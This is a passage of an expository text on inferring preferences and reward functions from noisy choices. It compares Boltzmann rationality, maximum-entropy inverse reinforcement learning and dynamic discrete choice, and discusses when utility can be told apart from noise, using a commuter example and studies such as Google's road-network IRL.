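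Fitting the amount of noise along with ω removes part of the difficulty. Conte and Hey (2026) point out in *REDRUM* that if all the utility differences in an experiment grow or shrink by the same factor, a change in β compensates, so the estimate of ω stays the same. Distortions can still arise when an experiment mixes tasks of different scales and the analyst assumes a single β for all of them. In their simulations, letting the noise vary between tasks in a simple way made the estimates stable again.

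But a model can fit the observed choices well and still make strange predictions about other choices. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, give the example of Anne, whose ω is 0.8, and Bob, whose ω is 0.3 and whose choices are noisier. Offered $8 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the $8 with a probability of 60 percent and Bob with 57 percent. If all the amounts triple, the probabilities rise to 62 percent for Anne and 65 percent for Bob, because tripling the money multiplies Anne's utility differences by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or about 2.16. The model therefore predicts that Bob will become much more careful as the stakes rise, while Anne will hardly change.

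Sung and Wincelberg prove that this utility function always leads to such reversals for some gambles, even if each person has a different kind of noise and the noise varies smoothly between pairs of options. They recommend changing the utility function instead. One of their alternatives is a weighted sum of two fixed functions of the same type, with only the weights differing between people. Because both people's utilities then combine the same two functions, neither scale can grow without limit relative to the other as the stakes rise.

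A random preference model is less helpful with Anne and Bob. Every risk-averse person prefers a sure $8 to an even chance of $4 or $12, so if ω is always above zero, the model predicts that both will always take the $8. It can't explain why either would gamble, or why one would gamble more often than the other, unless the analyst adds a separate chance of error.

Researchers also disagree about whether a reversal is always a fault. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that critics of additive noise demand too much. When both options are risky, a more risk-averse person won't necessarily pay more to swap the riskier one for the safer one, so it isn't obvious that they should choose the safer one more often. Keffert and Schweizer propose a weaker requirement, which some additive-noise models meet, including one that adds noise to the sure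 sum each gamble is worth instead of to its utility. That model works well for the $5 example, because the gap between $5 and the value of the gamble grows from $3.07 when ω is 0.75 to $3.89 when ω is 2, so the more risk-averse person gambles less. Sung and Wincelberg defend the stricter requirement by citing an experiment by Bruner (2017), in which more risk-averse people chose the safer options more often.

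## How do Boltzmann rationality and maximum-entropy methods compare with the other deviation models?

The commuter's choice between the bus and the train settles her journey for the day. But a driver who turns left at one junction has to choose again at the next, so the value of turning left depends on what she will do later. To infer her reward function, an observer therefore has to make assumptions about both how she deviates now and how she expects to choose later. Boltzmann rationality and maximum-entropy methods both use the softmax formula, but they make different assumptions about later choices, which can change the inferred reward.

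### Noisy now, perfect later

In a Markov decision process, Q*(s, a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for someone who takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action now by the values of the actions available one step later:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q*(s′, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.

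Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a Boltzmann-rational policy as a softmax of these values:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

For the commuter, Q* is m for the bus and p for the train, so the formula reduces to the logit. In longer problems, it describes someone who may make a mistake at any step but values each action as if she will make no mistakes afterward.

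Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) bases the likelihood of each observed action on this rule. They write α for β and interpret it as the observer's confidence in the decision-maker's skill. They also assume that she tries to maximize her reward without exploring, and that her policy never changes. The likelihood of her record is then the product of the probabilities of her actions. If most states probably have zero reward, the observer can combine this likelihood with a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that under this prior, if the observer knows the full policy and it is optimal, the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's method picks.

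Their formula again allows the trivial reward function because the posterior treats the softmax's denominator as a constant, although the denominator depends on the rewards. The posterior is then proportional to the prior times exp(α × the sum of Q* over the observed actions). Raising every state's reward by the same amount raises all of these Q* values. If the prior is uniform up to some maximum reward, no reward function is therefore more probable than the trivial one that gives every state the maximum. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* calls the exponential term an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. That paper instead uses the full softmax, where a constant added to every reward cancels out, and puts a prior on β so that the observer can also learn how reliable the decision-maker is.

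Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging over the posterior instead of taking its peak. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their averages were closer to the true rewards than the rewards inferred by Ng and Russell's method. This is mildly encouraging evidence of robustness, because neither kind of simulated decision-maker was Boltzmann-rational. One was a learning algorithm stopped before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead.

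### Matching averages

Maximum-entropy IRL derives the softmax without a theory of how people make mistakes. Suppose the commuter starts driving to work, choosing among routes that take 20, 27 and 34 minutes, and averages 24 minutes over many trips. Travel time is a feature, a measurable property of a route that may matter to her, and the observer assumes that a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that any policy with the same average features as hers has the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

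Many policies have an average of 24 minutes. She might take the shortest route 71 percent of the time and the longest 29 percent, or the shortest 43 percent and the middle one 57 percent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution with the highest entropy:

H = −Σ P(i) ln P(i)

Entropy is zero if one route is certain and highest if all routes are equally likely. Maximising it therefore adds no preference between routes beyond what the average requires. Gleave and Toyer (2022) give another justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The maximum-entropy distribution minimises the observer's worst-case expected log loss when the true distribution could be any that fits the averages. Log loss penalises assigning a low probability to what actually happens.

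To find this distribution, let fᵢ be the features of route i and f̄ her average. We attach a multiplier θ to the condition that the averages match and a multiplier μ to the condition that the probabilities add up to one:

−Σ P(i) ln P(i) + θ(Σ P(i)fᵢ − f̄) + μ(Σ P(i) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(i) is zero, so −ln P(i) − 1 + θfᵢ + μ = 0. Solving for P(i) gives

P(i) = exp(θfᵢ) / Z

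where Z is the sum of exp(θf) over all routes. The multiplier θ has become the reward for each unit of the feature. For the commuter, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and θ is about −0.1 per minute, so an extra seven minutes halves a route's probability.

The same θ maximizes the probability of her observed routes. The slope of the log-likelihood is her average minus the model's average. If her trips average 24 minutes and the model's average 26, the observer increases the penalty on time until the model's average falls to 24. The logit estimate of m matched the commuter's number of bus rides in the same way.

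The trivial reward function, where θ is zero, makes all three routes equally likely. The average would then be 27 minutes, but the observer recorded 24. A commuter would get a θ of zero only if their average was 27.

### One path or two

Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy can assign different probabilities to the same choices. Suppose action A leads to one path worth 1, and action B leads to a junction with two paths, each worth 1. Q* is 1 for both actions, so Boltzmann rationality gives each action a probability of 1/2. The path after A has a probability of 1/2, and the two paths after B have 1/4 each. Maximum entropy gives paths of equal reward equal probability, so each path has a probability of 1/3 and B has 2/3.

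The same behaviour therefore leads to different inferences. If the decision-maker chooses A half the time, an observer who uses Q* concludes that all the paths could be equally good. If β = 1 and the other two paths are still worth 1, an observer who uses maximum entropy concludes that the path after A is worth 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69.

In the Q* model, paths compete only with others at the same junction, so the best path may not be the most probable. Suppose A leads to one path worth 1, and B leads to three paths worth 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1. With β = 1, the Q* model gives the best path a probability of 20 percent and the worst 45 percent, while maximum entropy gives them 28 and 23 percent. Ziebart and colleagues use a road network of this shape to argue against the Q* model. The model can also give the same roads different probabilities on the return trip, because the paths branch at different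 junctions in that direction.

But maximum entropy depends on how the observer counts paths. If A leads to a path worth 2 and B leads to ten paths worth 1, maximum entropy with β = 1 predicts B 79 percent of the time, although every path after B is worse. The Q* model predicts B 27 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy prediction might be reasonable if the ten paths differ in ways the observer can't see, since one of them may suit the decision-maker very well that day. It makes no sense if they are nearly the same. For example, if a train and a bus are equally good, counting the train's two doors as separate paths raises the train's predicted share from one half to two thirds. In *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) also find that the classical model is limited in capturing the structure of a network of states, and they propose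 a broader class of entropy models.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and they kept 7,403 trips for testing. They measured how much of the real route, by distance, each method predicted correctly, and how often that overlap was at least 90 percent.

| Method | Average distance shared | Trips with at least 90% overlap |
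|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Q* model, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Q* model, route with the highest reward | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust describe this result as correctly predicting nearly 80 percent of paths, but that figure is the share of distance. Maximum entropy also gave the drivers' actual routes a probability about 2.9 times as high, on a geometric average, as the Q* model did. Its route predictions were only slightly better, so its larger advantage was in estimating each route's probability.

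### Random outcomes

A taxi driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. The commuter can choose the train, but she can't choose whether it runs well. An observer who maximises the entropy of whole paths would include this randomness along with her own. Suppose p is 0.5 and she has no preferences at all. The bus leads to one path and the train leads to two equally likely ones. If she takes the train with probability q, the entropy of the paths is

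−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + q ln 2

This is highest when q is 2/3, so the observer would expect her to favour the train just because its outcome is uncertain. Gleave and Toyer warn that ordinary entropy produces this bias towards uncertain and possibly risky actions.

For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper uses an approximation. It weights each path by the exponential of its reward times the probability of the chance events along it, and it assumes that these events have a limited effect on behaviour. They have a large effect for the commuter. With b = 1 and w = 0, the approximation gives the bus a weight of exp(βm) and the train a weight of

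p × exp(β) + (1 − p)

If β is 10 and p is 0.5, the two weights are equal when m is 0.93. The approximation therefore describes someone who would exchange a nearly perfect bus ride for an even gamble. Fitted to her eight mornings, it gives an m of 0.98, compared with 0.65 for the logit with the same β. The exponential for a good train journey is so large that it dominates the calculation, almost as if she could choose whether the journey went well.

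Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solve this problem by changing what they maximise. Causal entropy includes only the randomness in the decision-maker's actions, given what she knows when she takes them. It is the expected sum, over all time steps t, of

−γᵗ ln P(aₜ | sₜ)

The method still matches average features, and the result is again a softmax. We can see why by looking at a single decision. Suppose someone chooses the probabilities P(a) to maximise their expected value plus 1/β times their entropy:

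Σ P(a)Q(a) + H/β

The best probabilities are proportional to exp(βQ(a)), and substituting them back gives a total of (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(a)). Working backwards from the last decision, we can use this total as the value of each state, which gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

P(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

As β grows, V(s) approaches the value of the best action, and the soft Q approaches Q*. The method now takes an ordinary average over chance events outside the exponential, so the soft Q of the train is p, and the commuter's m is 0.65 again. If no transitions are random, causal entropy and path entropy are equal, so the split between A and B stays at one third to two thirds.

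Like the logit, this model gives every set of demonstrations a positive probability, as Gleave and Toyer point out, so contradictory demonstrations can't rule out every reward function except a trivial one.

### Does she expect her own noise?

The soft value of a state is higher than the value of its best action whenever there is more than one action. This is strange if the noise consists of mistakes, because someone who expects to make mistakes should value a decision less than its best option.

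Skalse and Abate suggest that causal entropy can nevertheless be a plausible model of limited rationality. In their example, a traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone who might miss a connection could sensibly take the direct train, even if a perfect planner would not. They argue that entropy roughly captures this reasoning because it favours plans that don't depend on getting every step right.

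Whether it does depends on how the observer describes the journey. Suppose the direct train is worth 1, and the other route is worth 1.1 if she makes her connection and 0 if she misses it through her own mistake. With β = 1, the models predict the following:

| Assumption about later choices | Value of the direct train | Value of the connecting route | Chance of taking the direct train |
|---|---|---|---|
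| Perfect choices (Q*) | 1 | 1.1 | 48% |
| Mistakes with softmax probabilities | 1 | 0.83 | 54% |
| Soft value, one way to ride the direct train | 1 | 1.39 | 40% |
| Soft value, two equally good ways to ride it | 1.69 | 1.39 | 58% |

The soft model makes the connecting route more attractive if the observer treats the direct train as offering no choices, but not if the observer counts choices that make no difference, such as sitting or standing. Skalse and Abate's definition counts them because it gives every state the same set of actions.

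### When the noise is a reason

Economists had used the soft Bellman equation long before computer scientists derived it from entropy. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's logit model from single choices to sequences of choices. In this dynamic discrete choice model, the reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a preference shock that the decision-maker sees before acting but the observer never sees. If the shocks are drawn independently each period from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, the probability of an action is the softmax of the soft Q. Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy IRL nearly isomorphic to this model.

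Shocks also explain why the soft value is higher than the value of the best action. The decision-maker doesn't know her future shocks, but she knows she will see them before she chooses. A choice between two paths that are each worth 1 on average is therefore worth more than 1. With β = 1, the expected value of the better path is 1 + ln 2, the same value that maximum entropy assigns to B.

In Rust's model, the commuter had a good reason to take the bus on the seventh morning, but the observer couldn't see it. Perhaps her bag was heavy and the bus stop was closer. The model represents such hidden reasons as shocks to the value of each action. The average shock on a chosen action is −(1/β) ln P(a | s), so it is larger for less probable choices. With m at 0.65 and β at 10, she had an 18 percent probability of taking the bus at p = 0.8. When she does take it on such a morning, the shock raises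 the value of the ride from 0.65 to 0.82 on average.

The two interpretations fit her choices equally well but support different advice. Suppose someone could make her take the train every time p is 0.8. If her bus rides are mistakes, this raises her average value from 0.77 to 0.80. If she has hidden reasons for them, it lowers her average from 0.82 to 0.80, because she can't take the bus on days when it suits her better. The softmax doesn't show whether the shocks are part of what she wants, so an adviser has to decide that separately.

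Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. They also describe a third interpretation, which Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proposed in 2015. In this interpretation, learning about one's options takes effort, and a softmax describes the choices of people who learn as much as is worth the effort. This explains a single choice, but for a sequence of choices the observer would also have to track what the decision-maker has learned so far.

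Rust's model makes the convenient but restrictive assumption that shocks are independent from one period to the next, given the state. If a sprained ankle makes the commuter take the bus all week, the model treats her five related choices as if they had five unrelated causes. Rawat and Rust report that methods exist for shocks that persist, but these methods require much more computation. Like other models that add noise to each option separately, Rust's model allows someone to choose the worse of two trains.

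### Millions of trips on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared these methods on the same data. It models the world's roads as a Markov decision process with 200 million states, one for each road segment. Google's researchers trained their model on 110 million trips and evaluated it on another 10 million, all from people using the app's navigation mode.

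One method can imitate three other methods by changing a single setting, the horizon H. A simulated driver makes her first H choices using the softmax policy from maximum entropy, then takes the best path to her destination. With H = 0, her choices have no noise and the method is equivalent to maximum-margin planning. With H = 1, she chooses noisily once and expects to follow the best path afterwards, which is Bayesian IRL with Q*. With an infinite horizon, the method is maximum entropy.

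The table shows how often each method's best route exactly matched the route someone took. These results come from nine test cities and use the most detailed reward model.

| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (H = 0) | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL (H = 1) | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| New method (H between the extremes) | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum entropy (H infinite) | 50.1% | 54.9% |

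Allowing for noise improved accuracy by about three percentage points. The kind of noise mattered much less. Maximum entropy was slightly better than Bayesian IRL for driving and slightly worse for two-wheelers. The threshold for statistical significance was loose (a p-value below 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05). The description of the roads made a larger difference. Under Bayesian IRL, replacing a simple linear reward with the most detailed one raised driving accuracy from 45.2 to 49.9 percent.

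A horizon of ten worked best and trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may consider many paths for the next few turns and approximate the rest. This is plausible, but a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is weak evidence about how people plan.

The study's improvements of 16 to 24 percent are relative to Google's earlier method, which used travel times plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent. The 24 percent improvement was for two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in a smaller area. These figures measure agreement with the routes people took, so they don't directly show that journeys improved. People in navigation mode see a suggested route, so some of their choices probably reflect Google's earlier suggestions as well as their own preferences.

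Some of the inferred rewards didn't reflect preferences. The most detailed model has 360 million parameters, including one for every connection in the road network. In Nottingham, it learned a large positive reward for a road with a gate. The map wrongly listed the road as private because of the gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the extra reward cancelled the penalty caused by the map error. This improved the recommended routes, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates.

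### The models side by side

| Model | What is random | Are costly deviations rarer? | Does she allow for noise in later choices? | What does a trivial utility predict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | Whether she slips | No | The analyst must decide | A coin toss, by convention |
| Random preference | Her utility function | She never makes mistakes | The analyst must decide | Nothing, because all options tie |
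| Boltzmann rationality with Q* | Her choice of action | Yes | No | Equal probability for each action |
| Maximum entropy over paths | Her path, as far as the observer knows | Yes | Yes, as a benefit | Equal probability for each path, if transitions are deterministic |
| Maximum causal entropy | Her choice of action | Yes | Yes, as a benefit | More weight on actions that leave more choices open |
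| Dynamic discrete choice | Shocks that only she sees | She makes no mistakes, but large sacrifices of observed reward are rare | Yes, as a benefit | The same as maximum causal entropy |

The difference in the last column affects how an observer recognises indifference. Someone who splits evenly between A and B looks indifferent under the Q* model, but under the entropy models she seems to prefer A's path. If every state offers the same number of actions, both kinds of model assign equal probabilities to all actions under a trivial reward, so this discrepancy disappears.

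On a road map with loops, maximum entropy may make no prediction if the reward is zero everywhere. A driver could circle a block any number of times before going home, so there are infinitely many paths, and they can't all have the same positive probability. Even a small penalty for each loop may not be enough. Suppose that at one junction she can circle either of two blocks, with a penalty of c each time and β = 1. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n loops, with a total weight of (2 × exp(−c))ⁿ, and the sum over all n is finite only if c is more than ln 2 (about 0.69). Google's researchers ran into this problem when rewards came close to zero, and they avoided it by choosing starting values and training settings carefully. Bayesian IRL and their own finite-horizon method don't have this problem.

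All the sequential models require a lot of computation, because each new candidate reward function changes the value of every later choice. Rawat and Rust estimate that updating all the values once takes roughly as many operations as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, although road networks take fewer because each road connects to only a few others. Maximum entropy then needs a second pass to work out how often the decision-maker would visit each state. Its advantage in deterministic problems is that its log-likelihood has no false peaks, so gradually improving the weights leads to the best fit. Economists can avoid much of the repeated work with a method that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993, which estimates the probability of each action directly from the data and uses these estimates to calculate the value of later choices.

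Bayesian IRL is harder if the observer wants a full posterior, because it must evaluate many reward functions instead of finding one. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, while methods based on causal entropy had scaled to much larger ones. The Google study applied the Q* model to large road networks by looking only for the most probable reward function, so the obstacle to scaling is computing the posterior more than using the Q* model.

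Nielsen and Jensen's approach, like Boltzmann rationality, assumes a true utility function and random departures from it. Their phrase "random deviations" would fit a constant error rate equally well, so it doesn't by itself imply that mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. Their second algorithm adapts to changing preferences, whereas Ramachandran and Amir assume a fixed policy. Nielsen and Jensen also use influence diagrams instead of Markov decision processes, but this difference is smaller than it seems, since Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derive "Maximum Causal Entropy Influence Diagrams" from the principle of maximum causal entropy.

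An analyst can put any of the three assumptions about later choices into an influence diagram. If she passes the average value of a late decision, errors included, back to earlier decisions, the diagram describes a poker player who expects to make mistakes. Passing back the value of the best option gives the Q* model, and passing back the soft value gives maximum causal entropy. Even if the observed choices were the same, the analyst would infer different utilities from the cards the player exchanged earlier.

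## Can the utility be told apart from the noise?

Suppose an observer has the right model of the commuter's deviations and has watched her long enough to know exactly how often she takes the bus at every p. Identifiability is the question of whether this information would determine her utility function and, if not, what would remain undetermined. Observing more choices of the same kind can't resolve whatever remains.

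### Strong preferences or little noise?

Under Boltzmann rationality, choices depend on β multiplied by differences in utility. If we leave b, m and w free, the commuter's formula becomes

P(bus at p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m − pb − (1 − p)w))).

With β = 10, b = 1, m = 0.65 and w = 0, she takes the bus 18 percent of the time when p is 0.8. With β = 1, b = 10, m = 6.5 and w still 0, her chance of taking the bus is the same as before at every value of p. Someone with weak preferences and little noise therefore behaves exactly like someone with strong preferences and a lot of noise.

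Her choices do show that the bus is 65 percent of the way from the worst outcome to the best. An observer who sets β to 5 when it is 10, and doesn't fix the scale of the utilities, will infer utilities that are twice as far apart but in the same proportions. Skalse and Abate prove the equivalent for sequential problems, where a wrong β rescales the reward function without changing how it ranks policies.

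Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the utilities are for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. By this test, the ambiguity is harmless when advising the commuter about her own journeys, but not when comparing her with other people. Suppose that, with b = 1 and w = 0, a colleague's choices fit a β of 5. The colleague may care half as much as the commuter about a good journey, or may care just as much and choose more noisily. A manager with one parking space to give away can't tell from their choices which of them would gain more.

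As β approaches zero, the probability of taking the bus approaches one half for every m, which is also what a trivial utility function predicts. At β = 0, no data could distinguish the commuter's utility function from a trivial one. When β is slightly above zero, distinguishing them takes an impractical amount of data. If β is 0.1 and m is 0.65, the commuter takes the bus 50.4 percent of the time at p = 0.5. An observer would need about 70,000 such mornings, or nearly 200 years, for the difference from a coin toss to reach two standard errors.

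### Mistake or change of mind?

The random part of her choices is also ambiguous. A model in which her preferences vary randomly can give the same choice probabilities as the logit at every p, so the term e that pushes her towards or away from the bus one morning could be an error or part of her preferences that day. If it is part of her preferences, the bus ride is worth M = m + e to her that morning, where m is 0.65. The observer could also count any fraction of e as error and the rest as preference. Whether an adviser should overrule her depends on how much of e is error.

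The earlier tests, such as offering her two trains with different odds, could separate additive noise from random preferences, but not mistakes from preferences. Suppose the true value of the bus ride never changes, but each morning she misjudges it and believes it is M. In any test, she would then choose exactly like someone with random preferences, yet every departure from m = 0.65 would be a mistake. Conversely, independent shocks to each option can be real reasons for a choice, as they are in Rust's model. The tests therefore show what kind of randomness is present, but not whether she would want it removed.

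### Rewards that move through time

In sequential problems, an observer also can't always tell whether someone values an action or what it leads to. Suppose the commuter can take driving lessons this year and get her licence next year. She values the lessons at −1 and the year with a licence at 2, and her discount factor is 0.9. Taking lessons is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. It would also be worth 0.8 if she valued the lessons themselves at 0.8 and the licence at zero. If the alternative is worth zero and β = 1, she takes lessons with 69 percent probability in both cases.

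The change from one reward function to the other is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. We assign a number Φ(s) to each state, called its potential, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 2 when she has a licence and 0 otherwise. The formula adds a state's potential when she reaches it and subtracts it when she leaves, discounted so that the two cancel exactly. The total changes only by the potential of the state where she started, which is the same for all her options.

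A reward function that depends on the next state can also change without changing the expected reward, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. Suppose the probability p that the train runs well is always 0.8. A good journey worth 1 and a bad one worth 0 then give the same expected reward as a good journey worth 0.9 and a bad one worth 0.4. The commuter's real record avoids this problem because p varies from day to day. When p is 0.5, for example, the expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.65.

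Skalse and Abate prove that, if β is known, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when a combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. This holds under both Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Reward functions that produce the same behaviour therefore rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment doesn't change.

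A noisy chooser can reveal more about her utility function than a perfect maximiser. A perfect maximiser's choices show which policies are best but, except in the simplest problems, not how the others compare. If someone's choices follow a softmax, she takes her second-best option more often than her third, which reveals the order of those two, and the frequencies show how far apart they are in utility. This extra information is only as reliable as the assumption that her noise follows the softmax formula.

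We can count how much stays open. With n states and k actions, a reward function r(s, a) has nk unknown numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts. For ten states and three actions, this means 30 unknowns and 20 facts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove for maximum causal entropy that the n missing numbers are the values of the states. For any values v(s) that the observer cares to invent, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy:

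r(s, a) = (1/β) ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

If we set every v(s) to zero, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the decision-maker takes it, divided by β. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits the behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true one. It explains every choice by immediate reward alone, as if the future made no difference to the decision-maker.

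### When the environment changes

These ambiguities matter when an adviser uses the inferred reward in a new situation. Suppose only half of learners now pass their driving test. Lessons are worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.1 to the commuter if she wants the licence, but still 0.8 if she enjoys the lessons. The reward functions that fitted her old behaviour equally well now lead to opposite advice.

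Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the transition probabilities leaves no guarantee, because S′-redistribution can involve very large numbers. If a good journey has probability p = 0.8, rewards of 21 for a good journey and −80 for a bad one give an expected reward of 0.8, the same as rewards of 1 and 0. At p = 0.79, the first pair gives −0.21 and the second gives 0.79. This is a worst case that a limit on the size of the rewards would exclude. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next.

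Some predictions are safe despite the ambiguity. A subsidy that makes lessons better by 0.5 raises their total value from 0.8 to 1.3 whether the commuter enjoys them or wants the licence, so an analyst can forecast the subsidy's effect without knowing which. Rawat and Rust cite work that identifies classes of such predictions.

### What narrows the possibilities

Observing the same person in a second environment can separate the explanations. After the pass rate falls to one half, a commuter who enjoys lessons still takes them 69 percent of the time, while for one who wants the licence the figure falls to 48 percent. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two people have the same reward function but different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant. The theorem also allows that no single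 reward may fit both policies, which would show that one of the assumptions was wrong.

The environments must differ enough to affect behaviour noticeably. If the pass rate fell only to 99 percent, the commuter who wants the licence would take lessons with a probability of 68.6 percent instead of 69.0, and small errors in estimating these frequencies could hide the difference. The theorem also assumes that β is known, and if it isn't, the scale of the utility function is undetermined as well.

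A deadline can substitute for a second environment. If the commuter will move abroad in a year and her licence won't be valid there, taking lessons now suggests that she enjoys them. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour over a limited period can identify, up to a constant, a reward that doesn't change during that period. The observer must know what the final state is worth, and the commuter's actions must be able to lead to a sufficiently wide variety of states.

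Economists more often add assumptions. They commonly treat the discount factor as known and assume that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. This isn't enough, since the discount factor and the pass rate were both known in the original lessons example and the rewards were still undetermined. Rawat and Rust describe the usual extra step of fixing the reward of one action in every state. This supplies the n missing numbers, and the observed probabilities then determine all the other rewards.

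Lee and colleagues made one such assumption in a study of people who read serialised fiction. They set the reward for giving up on a story to zero, which is plausible because later episodes can't affect a reader who has left. In other cases this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose having a licence gives the commuter peace of mind worth 2, even if she stays at home all year. An analyst who sets the reward for staying at home to zero in every state will conclude that she enjoys the lessons. The model will fit her choices perfectly but will fail to predict them when the pass rate changes.

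Another approach is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers inferred a reward function for a simulated four-legged "ant" from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. A method that had learned only to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, but one that separated the immediate reward from the value of future states let the ant learn a new way to crawl. The proof that this separation works requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state, so it would not cover a commuter who enjoys the lessons themselves.

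### Any behaviour fits any reward

So far the observer has known how utility leads to choice, apart from the amount of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and slips. The observer knows the person's complete policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

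Their argument starts from the fact that behaviour shows only the combined result. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, since a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can ignore the reward there too. The commuter's record fits all of these descriptions:

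| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good journeys, with m = 0.55 | She takes the better option, but slips on the seventh morning |
| Nothing, because every outcome has zero reward | She follows a fixed routine that produces her record |
| To do exactly what she did each morning | She takes the better option every time |
| To avoid doing what she did each morning | She takes the worse option every time |
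| Bad journeys, with every utility negated | She takes the worse option, except on the seventh morning |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. A short program can compute the policy from such a pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of three absurd pairs: a planner that follows the policy regardless of reward, with zero reward; a planner that maximizes a reward for doing whatever the person did; and a planner that minimizes a reward for avoiding it. These pairs are therefore always among the simplest, or close to them.

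The routine can be described about as compactly as a preference for good journeys plus an occasional slip, because it doesn't have to list every choice. Its program could calculate which option gives better journeys, add the slip, and produce the policy, while the official reward stayed at zero. The commuter's preferences would still be in the description, but wrongly labelled as part of the routine instead of the reward.

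Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we negate the reward and reverse how the planner responds to it, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. The scale ambiguity also allows a change of sign. The formula for the commuter's choices gives the same probabilities if β is −10 and all her utilities are negated, and only the assumption that β is positive rules this out.

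Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a reasonable description of a person is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable planner would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people have tried and failed for centuries to find a simple theory of human rationality. If they are right, preferring simpler descriptions leads to the wrong answer. Even if they are wrong, simplicity can't choose between the commuter who wants good journeys and the one who wants bad ones.

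The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable description is a single symbol, but such a language would already contain the answer. Taking a program's running time into account doesn't remove the problem either.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward or the planner that behaviour can't establish. Every deviation model in the earlier sections makes some. A constant error rate below one half, or a positive β, means that the commuter usually acts in her own interest, which excludes the negated utilities. To exclude the possibility that she wanted to do exactly what she did, the observer also has to assume that a bus ride has the same value on different mornings.

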